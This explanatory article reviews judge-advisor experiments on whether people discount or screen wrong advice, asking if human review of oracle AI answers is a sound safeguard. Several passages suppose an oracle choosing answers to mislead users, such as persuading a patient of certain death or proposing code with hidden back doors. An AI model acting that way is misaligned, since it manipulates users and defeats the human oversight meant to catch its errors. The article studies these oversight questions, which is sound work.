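# How well people screen machine advice: the evidence from judge-advisor experiments

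## What is the claim that people will screen a machine's answers?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea appeals to people who fear that a very capable system could do great damage by acting on goals that conflict with human ones, because an oracle leaves action to its users. But in *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw "considerable challenges" even in this narrow design. One difficulty is that people can do harm by following a wrong or misleading answer.

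A common claim is that a person decides whether to act on a machine's answer and will refuse the bad ones. Screening means giving wrong advice less weight than right advice, or rejecting it more often. Psychologists have studied something close to this since the 1990s, in experiments where people make a judgment, receive advice and then judge again. Most of those experiments used advice from other people, but a growing number use advice from algorithms and, lately, from chatbots.

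### The case for human review, and the answers to it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued for relying on human review, an approach he called "tool AI". He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

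Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both start by calculating, from a fixed body of data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, to "consider, use and export or discard". He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he expected the same of very capable AI.

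He distinguished tools from oracles because the discussions of oracles he had read treated them as agents that had their own goals and that people hoped to confine. A tool in his sense has no goals and so no reason to trick anyone, though it may misread a question and rank the wrong option first. Bostrom uses "oracle" more broadly in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle may be either a tool without goals or an agent that can act only through its answers. Both kinds can present a wrong option, which the user has to notice. An answer that a capable system selected to mislead would presumably be harder to catch than an accidental error.

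Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of the reply concerns a step that Karnofsky treated as easy, showing the user why the recommended action is a good one. If a user asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer would be a search through billions of possible continuations. If an oracle outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm just by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, so the example shows only that reading an answer may not be enough to check it.

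Suppose the designers then require answers that people can understand. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show what might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and certain, and the patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The patient understood the answer and judged it credible, but could not tell from the text that the system had chosen it for its effect on the reader.

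In the comments below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how review would work. Programmers write a program that computes a plan, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no code for carrying it out. They run the program and examine the output. If the plan appears destructive, they adjust the program until the plan appears safe and desirable, and only then do they carry it out by other means. The procedure therefore depends on how well the reviewers can recognize a destructive plan. Yudkowsky doubted that the printout would be readable, since most AI algorithms do not produce reasons that people can follow. Karnofsky answered that programmers have repeatedly built interfaces that make unfamiliar calculations usable, such as route maps. Neither had evidence on how often a reviewer would be right. Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought a good deal about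 what, and how much, people gain by approving a machine's suggestions, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

The claim that people will screen a machine's answers is strongest for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. *From Superinelligence*, one reader's notes on Bostrom's book, lists this among the points in favour of oracles. For example, finding the factors of a very large number may take enormous computation, but checking them takes one multiplication. The notes also mention putting a question to several oracles and comparing the answers, but they add that an oracle offers only limited protection against foolish use by its operator.

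*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent proposal that requires less of the user, a "Scientist AI" that resembles an oracle. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that the system's answers would still affect the world, because users act on them. One of their core safety requirements is that humans understand why the system produces a statement, and they want users to be able to question any part of a justification in more detail. But they expect that the system's most precise answers will often be hard to interpret fully, much like an expert's intuition.

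Bengio and colleagues add a check that does not depend on the user. A second copy of the system would estimate whether revealing an answer could cause harm, and the answer would stay hidden if the risk passed a threshold. They acknowledge that an AI nobody had reason to trust might propose code with back doors that human reviewers could not detect. They base their case for safety mainly on making the answers honest, and treat human judgment as one of several layers of protection.

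### The premises of the reply

Stated in full, the screening reply needs four things to be true:

1. An oracle's answer does nothing until a person acts on it.
2. The person judges the answer before acting.
3. That judgment catches bad answers often enough.
4. People do not stop judging as they grow used to the system.

An oracle's answer does nothing by itself, largely by definition. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) likewise assume in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that a faulty system does harm only if people come to believe its answers or do as it recommends. Their participants often followed an assistant that was wrong every time. But the premise that answers do nothing by themselves can fail in practice. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build a program that repeatedly asks what to do next and automatically carries out each answer.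 Experiments on advice cannot show whether anyone will do so, because that depends on engineering and rules.

An organisation can require a signature before a machine's answer is used, so whether a person judges the answer first is also partly a matter of rules. Whether the person who signs has really looked at the answer is an empirical question. Yudkowsky observed that much software runs without human approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car changes its fuel mix, usually because human input isn't worth the trouble.

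People may not check a machine's answer even when checking takes little effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. A citation is about as easy to verify as an answer can be, and the lawyers had the training to verify it.

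The claim is that people's judgment catches bad answers often enough. An experiment can measure how often people catch them, but how often is enough depends on the stakes. If a user asks 1,000 questions, receives ten bad answers and catches nine of them, one gets through. That is an excellent record for restaurant recommendations but a poor one for drug doses, because a single missed error may kill somebody.

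The last premise is about change over time, and Karnofsky's own proposal gives some reason to doubt it. Once the program had reliably produced good plans, he wrote, "more automation may be called for", and he suggested that programmers could drop particular steps of human review after those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible if later answers resemble earlier ones, but it leaves the user unprotected if the bad answer comes late or on a subject where the system has no record. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that people who let a system do their thinking may lose the skill and motivation to do it themselves, and with them the ability to judge how far to trust the system.

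The reply therefore depends on whether people examine the machine's answers, how well they tell the bad ones from the good, and whether they keep doing both.

### The judge-advisor experiment

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. All the data came from experiments using the judge-advisor system, in which a person, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and may then revise their own. Researchers credit this design to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995).

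A typical task is guessing a stranger's age from a photograph, as in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* (2025). Suppose the judge first estimates 40. The judge then sees that estimate beside the advice, 50, and enters a revised estimate. A judge who stays at 40 has ignored the advice, and one who enters 50 has adopted it fully. One who enters 43 has moved three tenths of the way towards the advice, and researchers call this fraction the weight of advice.

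This simple design gives the experimenter a good deal of control. The experimenter knows the person's true age, so they can tell whether the revision helped. They can also make the advice wrong on purpose, or attribute the same number to a novice, an expert or an algorithm. In some versions, the judge chooses between two answers instead of estimating a number, and after seeing the advice either switches or keeps the first answer.

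Someone who consults an oracle is in much the same position as the judge. Both receive an answer, often without the reasoning behind it, and decide what to do with it. The first estimate also gives the researcher a record of what the person thought before the advice arrived, which ordinary use of a machine rarely provides. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a user who agrees with an oracle followed it or already thought the same. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) recounts how researchers first used the method for human advisors and later extended it to AI.

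Judge-advisor experiments only partly resemble consulting an oracle. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and described the usual laboratory set-up. Participants do not choose whether to receive advice, the advisor is an anonymous stranger, the decision takes minutes, and often the only stake is a small payment. Someone who turns to an oracle has usually chosen to ask, and may ask because they have no answer of their own. Requiring a first estimate probably makes screening easier than in ordinary use, since the judge always has something to compare the advice with.

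### Why distrust is not enough

Research on machine advice has produced two findings that seem to conflict. Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than on a person or oneself, even though the algorithm is at least as accurate. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

The screening reply is right only if people give less weight to bad machine advice than to good. Findings of aversion and appreciation don't show whether they do, because both concern how much weight people give to machine advice in general. People who give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants are discounting it, and they can discount every answer equally without screening any of them.

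An invented example shows the difference. An oracle gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, to each of three users.

| User | Accepts, of 90 right answers | Accepts, of 10 wrong answers | Wrong share of what the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary, does not screen | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| Trusting, does not screen | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Trusting, screens | 81 | 3 | about 4% |

The wary user acts on only three wrong answers, the same number as the user who screens, but also rejects 63 right ones. The answers the wary user accepts are wrong exactly as often as the oracle's answers overall, so asking the oracle 30 questions and believing every answer would, on average, have had the same result. This kind of distrust reduces harm only by reducing use of the machine, since the wary user is no better at rejecting wrong answers than right ones.

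The same thing can happen with numerical advice. Suppose a judge guesses that the person in the photograph is 40 and always moves three tenths of the way toward the advice. The judge will move to 43 if the advice is 50, and to 49 if it is 70. If the person is actually 42, the worse advice has moved the judge further. A judge who screens advice would have moved a smaller share of the way toward 70, or perhaps not moved at all.

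Being cautious about a source is also different from catching a bad answer. Bailey and colleagues found that people move further towards advice when the advisor is described as better. This is reasonable, but they point out that people lose the benefit when they mistake inaccurate advice for good advice. An oracle's excellent record would also lend credibility to its rare bad answers. To catch those, the user has to find something wrong with the answer itself or look for evidence elsewhere.

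Asking people how much they trust a machine will not show whether they can screen its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. It includes accepting machine advice that is wrong, while underreliance includes rejecting advice that is right. The wary user in the table does both, accepting three wrong answers and rejecting 63 right ones.

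## How is the use of advice measured, and what would show screening?

Most experiments on advice report how far judges moved towards the advisor's answer. To find out whether judges screened the advice, researchers also have to compare judges' responses to right and wrong advice.

### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

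Suppose a judge first estimates 80, the advisor says 160, and the judge settles on 100. The judge has moved 20 of the 80 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out that this measure treats the final estimate as a weighted average. In this example, that average is a quarter of 160 plus three quarters of 80.

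The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would divide by zero. This is rare when the possible answers cover a wide range. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) asked 83 German students to estimate the yearly rainfall of 72 cities from a few imperfect measurements. They excluded the only four cases (0.07%) in which the advice matched the first estimate.

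Near matches between the first estimate and the advice cause more trouble, because a few of them can distort an average. Suppose the first estimate is 80 and the advice is 82. If the judge has second thoughts unrelated to the advice and ends at 85, the weight is 2.5. If the judge ends at 78, it is −1. If the advice were 160, the same changes would give weights of only about 0.06 and −0.03.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) illustrates two remedies. One summary leaves out rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate. The paper also fits a single weight to all rounds together, so each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate. A round with a gap of 40 counts 16 times as much as a round with a gap of 10, so the fitted weight mostly describes what people do when they disagree strongly with the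 advisor.

The weight is below 0 when a judge moves away from the advice and above 1 when the judge goes past it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, put such cases at perhaps less than 5%. Researchers usually truncate these weights, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

Truncation can make people look more influenced by bad advice than they were. A judge who ignores the advice but often has second thoughts might, by chance, produce a weight of 0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half. The true average is 0, but after truncation it is 0.1. To avoid this, Schultze and Chen kept negative values down to −1 in their experiment with the 83 students. In some rounds the students knew that the advisor, a computer simulation, had no measurements and was picking a number at random. Students who had measurements of their own still gave these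 guesses a small average weight of 0.08, when the best weight was 0.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression. An earlier conference poster by Rebholz (2023) and the same colleagues gives the model, in which the final estimate equals w times the advice, plus (1 − w) times the first estimate, plus random error. The weight w can differ between people and between questions, and it can depend on factors such as whether the advice came from an algorithm. Researchers could use the same model to test for screening by letting w depend on whether the advice was right.

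Even a weight of 0 doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. A program created the advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, the students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. A machine that repeats a user's mistake could therefore make the user more confident in it without changing the estimate.

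### Why an average weight can mislead

Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a pooled average weight of 0.39 across many experiments, but they warn against concluding that people consistently move 39% of the way toward the advice. If people kept their first estimate in 45 of 100 judgments, moved halfway to the advice in 32 and adopted it in 23, the average weight would be 0.39, although nobody moved 39% of the way in any judgment.

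Real data often look like this. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people revising an estimate tend to either choose one of the two numbers or average them. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that judges in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one number in close to 50% of cases, averaged in about 20%, and used some other weight in the remaining cases, more than 30%.

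A larger 2026 analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, combined over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Judges compromised most often overall, and fully adopted the advice fairly rarely. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

These findings can be reconciled because Helmer and colleagues count every weight between 0 and 1 as a compromise. By that definition, Soll and Larrick's averaging and "other weight" cases are both compromises, and together they make up about half of the data. The remaining cases, in which judges chose one number, are divided between declining and adopting the advice, so compromise is the largest of the three categories in Soll and Larrick's data too.

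Helmer and colleagues used a "dual-hurdle" model, in which a person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only someone who compromises then decides how far to move. Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm, and found that the difference arose because people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright in the first step, not because of those who compromised. An average weight alone would not show where the difference arose. This matters for oracles because someone who adopts an answer outright has made no adjustment that could reduce an error.

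Groups with similar averages can also behave differently. In a second experiment, Schultze and Chen gave the rainfall task to 149 German and 142 Chinese students, whose average weights on the advice were 0.37 and 0.44, respectively. The German students most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often averaged it with their own estimates.

### How much weight does advice deserve?

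Showing that people discount advice requires knowing how much weight it deserved. That weight is simple to work out when the judge and the advisor make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low.

Let J be the standard deviation of the judge's errors and A the standard deviation of the advisor's. These measure how widely each person's answers scatter around the truth. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's error. Because the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error is:

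(1 − w)²J² + w²A²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Its slope with respect to w is −2(1 − w)J² + 2wA², and setting the slope to zero gives:

best weight = J² / (J² + A²)

In words, it is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Bednarik and Schultze derive the same result differently, assuming normally distributed errors.

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight for the advice is 0.5. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. Even then, the judge shouldn't adopt the advice completely, because the first estimate still contains some independent information. A weight of 0.8 reduces the standard deviation of the final error to 8.9, compared with 10 for full adoption and 12.8 for a weight of 0.39.

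The same weight of 0.39 would be too high for a poor advisor. If the advisor's standard deviation were twice the judge's, the best weight would be 0.2.

People rarely know precisely how accurate they and their advisors are, but they can make moderate mistakes about this and still get most of the benefit of advice. Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when judges misjudge their own skill. If a judge is exactly as accurate as the advisor but believes the advisor's error variance is three times as large as their own, the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, the judge's error variance falls to 62.5% of its original level, compared with 50% under equal weighting, so the judge still gets three quarters of the possible improvement.

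#### Shared errors and biased advisors

The calculation changes if the judge and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes, as a person and a chatbot might if both relied on the same faulty article. Write r for the correlation between their errors. The best weight becomes:

(J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

For two equally accurate people, the best weight on the advice is still 0.5, but averaging helps less as the correlation between their errors rises. When the advisor is more accurate, the best weight on the advice increases with the correlation. If the standard deviation is 20 for the judge's errors and 10 for the advisor's, the best weight rises from 0.8 at zero correlation to 0.875 at a correlation of 0.25. It reaches 1 at a correlation of 0.5, where the judge's estimate adds nothing useful to the advice.

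Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain the benefit of averaging in terms of "bracketing", meaning that the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the answer is 100 and one person guesses 90 and the other 110, their errors cancel. If they guess 110 and 130, the average is 120, which is worse than the better guess.

Løhre and Halkjelsvik analyzed data from a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. Contestants received advice on 147 judgments and gave it an average weight of 0.58, more than they gave their own estimates. Yet their answers improved little on average, and averaging their own estimate with the advice every time would hardly have helped either. The weight a judge gives advice therefore does not show whether the advice was useful or whether the judge was careful.

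A biased advisor gives answers that are systematically too high or too low. If the advice is too high by b on average, and the judge cannot correct for this, the best weight falls to J² / (J² + A² + b²). In the example with standard deviations of 20 and 10, a bias of 20 lowers the best weight from 0.8 to 0.44. A judge who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and return to a weight of 0.8. When the judge and advisor share a bias, averaging cannot remove it, and Bednarik and Schultze note that choosing the more accurate estimate then becomes more attractive.

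Suppose instead that an oracle is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. Errors in 99 of its answers have a standard deviation of 10, and one answer is off by 200. If the judge's own standard deviation is 20 and the judge has to give all 100 answers the same weight, the best weight is again about 0.44. That is too low for the 99 good answers, and the bad one still pulls the judge's estimate 89 units off course. A judge who could recognise the bad answer would do better on all 100 by ignoring it and giving the others more weight.

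### Why a low average weight does not show screening

If half of the advice is bad, a judge who gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.4 has the same average weight as a judge who gives good advice 0.8 and bad advice 0. Average weights alone therefore can't show that only the second judge screens the advice.

If a bad answer is 200 units too high and both judges start with the correct estimate, the steady judge ends 80 units too high, while the selective judge does not move. The selective judge also gains more from the good answers if 0.8 is the right weight for them.

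An experimenter can tell the steady judge from the selective judge by calculating separate averages for good and bad advice. The difference between the averages is 0 for the steady judge and 0.8 for the selective judge. To test whether people can spot a bad answer, the experimenter should make the good and bad answers appear to come from the same source, so that a label such as "novice" does not give the bad ones away.

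The experimenter also has to consider how far each piece of advice is from the judge's first estimate. In the experiment on distances between capitals, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave the most weight to advice moderately far from their own estimate and gradually less to advice further away. Very wrong answers tend to be far away, so a person who simply distrusts surprising numbers will often give less weight to wrong advice than to right advice. This counts as screening, and it can work well for people who know the subject. But it also leads them to reject surprising answers that are correct, and getting such answers may be the main reason for consulting an oracle. Researchers can test whether people can do more than this by comparing the weight they give to right and wrong answers that are similarly far from their first estimates.

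Giving less weight to more distant advice can also protect people less than it appears to. Schultze and colleagues found that as advice got further from people's initial estimates, people gave it less weight but still changed their estimates by a larger amount. For example, a weight of 0.5 on advice 20 units away moves the estimate by 10 units, while a weight of 0.3 on advice 100 units away moves it by 30.

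#### When a small movement changes the decision

Partly discounting wrong advice reduces the error it causes in an estimate, but many decisions are all or nothing. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease and would order an invasive test at 20%. A machine wrongly puts the chance at 50%. If the doctor gives the machine's advice a weight of 0.39, the new estimate is 10 + 0.39 × 40, or 25.6%. The doctor orders the test, as would a doctor who believed the machine completely.

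In this case the doctor would avoid the test only if the weight stayed below 0.25. A false estimate can also be too low. A doctor who starts at 25% and receives a false estimate of 5% will end at 17.2% with a weight of 0.39, and will not order a test that the patient may need.

Doctors may well give a machine more weight than this. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a 2022 study in which general practitioners estimated the risk of cancer from written descriptions of patients, saw an algorithm's estimate and then revised their own. They gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54, which would raise the doctor's estimate in the example above from 10% to 31.6%. The algorithm had been validated, so the doctors may have been right to use it. The result shows how much such advice can move professionals, but not whether they would notice an error in it.

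To judge how well discounting advice protects people, researchers need to know how often wrong advice moves people's estimates past the point at which they would act. They can ask participants for a decision as well as an estimate, or set a threshold in advance and count how many final estimates cross it.

### Measures for choices between options

Many questions to an oracle have no numerical answer, such as which of two treatments to choose or whether a statement is true. For these questions, researchers can calculate a switch rate, the share of cases in which a person changes their first answer to match the advice.

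The switch rate should be calculated only from cases in which the advice differs from the person's first answer. Suppose a person already agrees with the machine on 70 of 100 questions and switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30. The person's final answers match the machine's 82% of the time, mostly because they agreed before the advice arrived, but the switch rate is 40%.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes an experiment on two-option decisions in which people saw a machine's advice only when it contradicted their first choice. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer after the machine agreed with it. Showing only contradictory advice saves time, but it leaves out cases in which the person and the machine make the same mistake. Schultze and colleagues' finding about confidence suggests that agreement may make such a mistake harder to correct later.

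A switch rate has the same limitation as an average weight, because it combines good switches with bad ones. To look for screening, researchers compare how often a person accepts right advice with how often the same person accepts wrong advice. The gap between these two acceptance rates is the person's discrimination, which is distinct from their overall willingness to accept advice.

Signal detection theory can separate the two. It assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. The user accepts an answer when its impression is above a cutoff.

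Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher criterion means that the user is less willing to accept answers in general. The formulas are:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

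c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right answers) + z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. The table applies the formulas to the three invented users from the previous section and to a fourth case, in which the user who screens has become more cautious after a warning.

| User | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c |
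|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary, does not screen | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Trusting, does not screen | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Trusting, screens | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Screens, after a warning | 56% | 5% | 1.81 | 0.74 |

The warning reduces the acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 5%, but it also increases the rejection of right answers from 10% to 44%. The user has raised the cutoff for accepting an answer, while d′, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has not changed. If a study reported only the fall in accepted wrong answers, readers might conclude that the warning had taught the user to recognise errors. The higher cutoff may be worthwhile when a wrong answer could be fatal, but not when most of the machine's value lies in the answers the user now rejects.

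The basic form of these formulas rests on the assumption that impressions of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread. The formulas also give no finite result when someone accepts all or none of the answers in a group, so researchers usually make a small correction in such cases.

A study also needs enough wrong answers to estimate how often people accept them. If a person sees ten and accepts three, the observed rate is 30%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Experimenters can pool many participants or include more errors than a good machine would normally make, though frequent errors may make people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

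All of these measures require someone to decide which answers were right. This is simple when the question is the distance between two cities, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a user accepts ten sentences of medical advice and one is false, a single mark of "right" or "wrong" would be too coarse. Researchers would have to score each claim separately and check whether the user relied on the false one.

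## When do people discount advice, and does it protect them?

People who receive advice from a stranger usually stay closer to their own first estimate than they should, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. It limits the influence of bad advice, but may limit that of good advice just as much.

### How much people discount

Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 346 measurements of the weight of advice. The pooled weight was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), below the 0.5 that would mean equal weighting. Their tests could not rule out publication bias, and studies with low weights seemed to be missing, so people may discount advice somewhat more than the average indicates.

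The description of the advisor made the most difference. People gave advice an average weight of 0.48 when the description suggested it would be good (by calling the advisor an expert, for example), 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested the advice would be poor. Bailey and colleagues concluded that the last two did not differ, although one of their analyses found a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.037). Either way, people gave nearly as much weight to an advisor described as poor as to one they knew nothing about.

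Perceived quality was also the only feature that predicted how much weight people gave advice after Bailey and colleagues controlled for the others. They stressed that actual accuracy did not predict weight, but they had left it out of this combined analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the measurements. When they analysed actual accuracy alone, it did predict weight. The meta-analysis therefore leaves open whether people give less weight to bad advice than to good when the advisors are described in the same way.

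When the description was neutral, the weight people gave advice also depended on the type of question. It averaged 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. So on average, people did not discount advice on subjective or uncertain questions, where errors are hardest to spot.

### What makes people give advice more or less weight

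Harvey and Fischer (1997) had people learn to predict a quantity from a set of cues and then offered them an advisor's estimate. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports that participants moved about 20% to 30% of the way towards that estimate. Participants gave more weight to experienced advisors than to novices, but Løhre and Halkjelsvik note that even experienced participants moved some way towards a novice's advice. Harvey and Fischer thought people were reluctant to reject help.

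Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, and then showed them another estimate. The students gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, cite this work as evidence that people can tell very good advice from very bad even when nobody tells them which is which, arguably because very bad advice looks implausible. This kind of screening may work only when advice is very good or very bad.

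Yaniv's own experiments used similar questions. In one, 30 students estimated 15 dates, saw an estimate by another student chosen at random, and could then revise their answers. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. The advisors were about as accurate as the students, but the students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. Their average error still fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice more weight would have reduced the error only slightly further, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

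A sample question from the experiment shows how discounting advice can make an answer less accurate. A student who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 sees an advisor's estimate of 1830. The canal opened in 1869. Averaging the two estimates gives an answer less than two years off, while putting a weight of 0.27 on the advice gives 1885, which is 16 years off.

#### Knowledge and distance

Students whose first estimates were more accurate gave the advice less weight (0.20) than the others did (0.33). In a second experiment, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each student's first estimate. The more knowledgeable half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice a weight of 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave far advice (0.49) about as much weight as near advice (0.44). Yaniv suggested that when advice is very different from their own answer, people who know the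 subject infer that the advisor is wrong, while people who know less infer that they are wrong themselves.

Schultze and colleagues found only a slight decline in the weight people gave to more distant advice. When they combined the data from six experiments, participants gave the most weight to advice about 64% above or below their first estimate. Beyond that point, the weight fell reliably in only three of the six experiments. The researchers also told some participants that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study, and others that the advisor had ranked 78th. When the advice was at least moderately far from their own estimate, participants ignored the better advisor about 20% of the time and the worse one almost 40%, so even the worse advisor had some influence on most answers.

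#### Difficulty and confidence

People also take more advice on difficult questions (Gino and Moore, 2007). Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* cites the same paper for the idea that this may be because people facing a hard task tend to underestimate their ability relative to others'. This matters for oracles because people are likely to consult them about things they find hard.

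Earlier studies found that people who are more confident in their first estimate take less advice, but confidence did not significantly predict advice-taking when Bailey and colleagues compared whole samples. Confidence helps people screen advice only if they are more confident when they are right. Yaniv notes that people are more confident about easy questions than hard ones, as they should be, but that they generally overestimate their chance of being correct. A user who is confident but wrong will tend to reject advice that would have corrected the mistake.

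Contradictory advice does not seem to lower people's confidence much. In Schultze and colleagues' experiment on distances between capitals, people gained confidence when the advice was close to their own estimate, but this gain disappeared once the advice was 35% to 40% away. Even then, people were on average about as confident in their final answer as in their first.

### Why people discount

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. They therefore find more support for their own estimate, especially if they know a lot about the subject. If he is right, people should discount an oracle less when it gives persuasive reasons, even if its answer is wrong.

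One experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that people favor their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them. According to Jaquiery, Soll and Mannes (2011) collected people's first estimates and later showed people those estimates beside the advice, but secretly swapped the labels on some questions. People gave more weight to whichever number was labeled as their own. If they had been relying on their reasons, they should have found their real estimate more convincing under either label.

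The swapped labels fit better with a self-favouring bias, in which people trust an opinion more because it is theirs. Yaniv objects that this bias alone does not explain why people who know less take more advice, or why people give more weight to good advice than to poor advice. Both explanations may be partly right, since a person could generally favour their own opinion and still adjust for how much they know.

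Another proposed explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from one number and adjust too little. The judge would anchor on their first estimate and not move far enough towards the advice. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) reports that studies comparing the explanations have found more support for the other two.

Jaquiery questions whether discounting advice is a mistake. It lowers accuracy in a laboratory where every advisor is trying to help, but people bring habits from everyday life, where advisors may be hostile or may put less thought into a question than the person who has to live with the result. In Jaquiery's computer simulations of evolution, selection favoured discounting when some advisors might mislead, when advice was noisier than the agent's own estimate, and when agents could not tell what an advisor's expressions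 of confidence meant.

Jaquiery also tested whether people become more cautious when they have reason to be. Participants estimated dates with help from two advisors. The instructions described one as always giving the best advice possible and the other as someone who "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". In fact, a program generated both advisors' answers in the same way, with equal accuracy. Before revising, participants rated each piece of advice for honesty. The 17 people in the final analysis gave a weight of 0.60 to advice they rated honest and 0.18 to advice they rated deceptive. They gave even advice they rated honest less weight if it came from the suspect advisor (0.48 rather than 0.67). A second experiment, with 46 people and a new advisor on every question, produced a similar pattern.

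These experiments are small, but they support the view that people discount advice more when they suspect bad intentions. They do not show that participants suspected the advice that deserved it. Participants were more likely to call advice deceptive when it was further from their own estimate, and more likely still if it came from the suspect advisor, whose advice was just as good.

### Does discounting protect people?

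Discounting limits the damage from bad advice. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 75 participants two pieces of advice for each date they estimated, one near their first estimate and one far from it. When both pieces pointed away from the truth, participants moved 37% of the way towards the average of the two, and their errors grew by 20%. When both pointed towards the truth, they moved 46% of the way, and their errors shrank by 15%.

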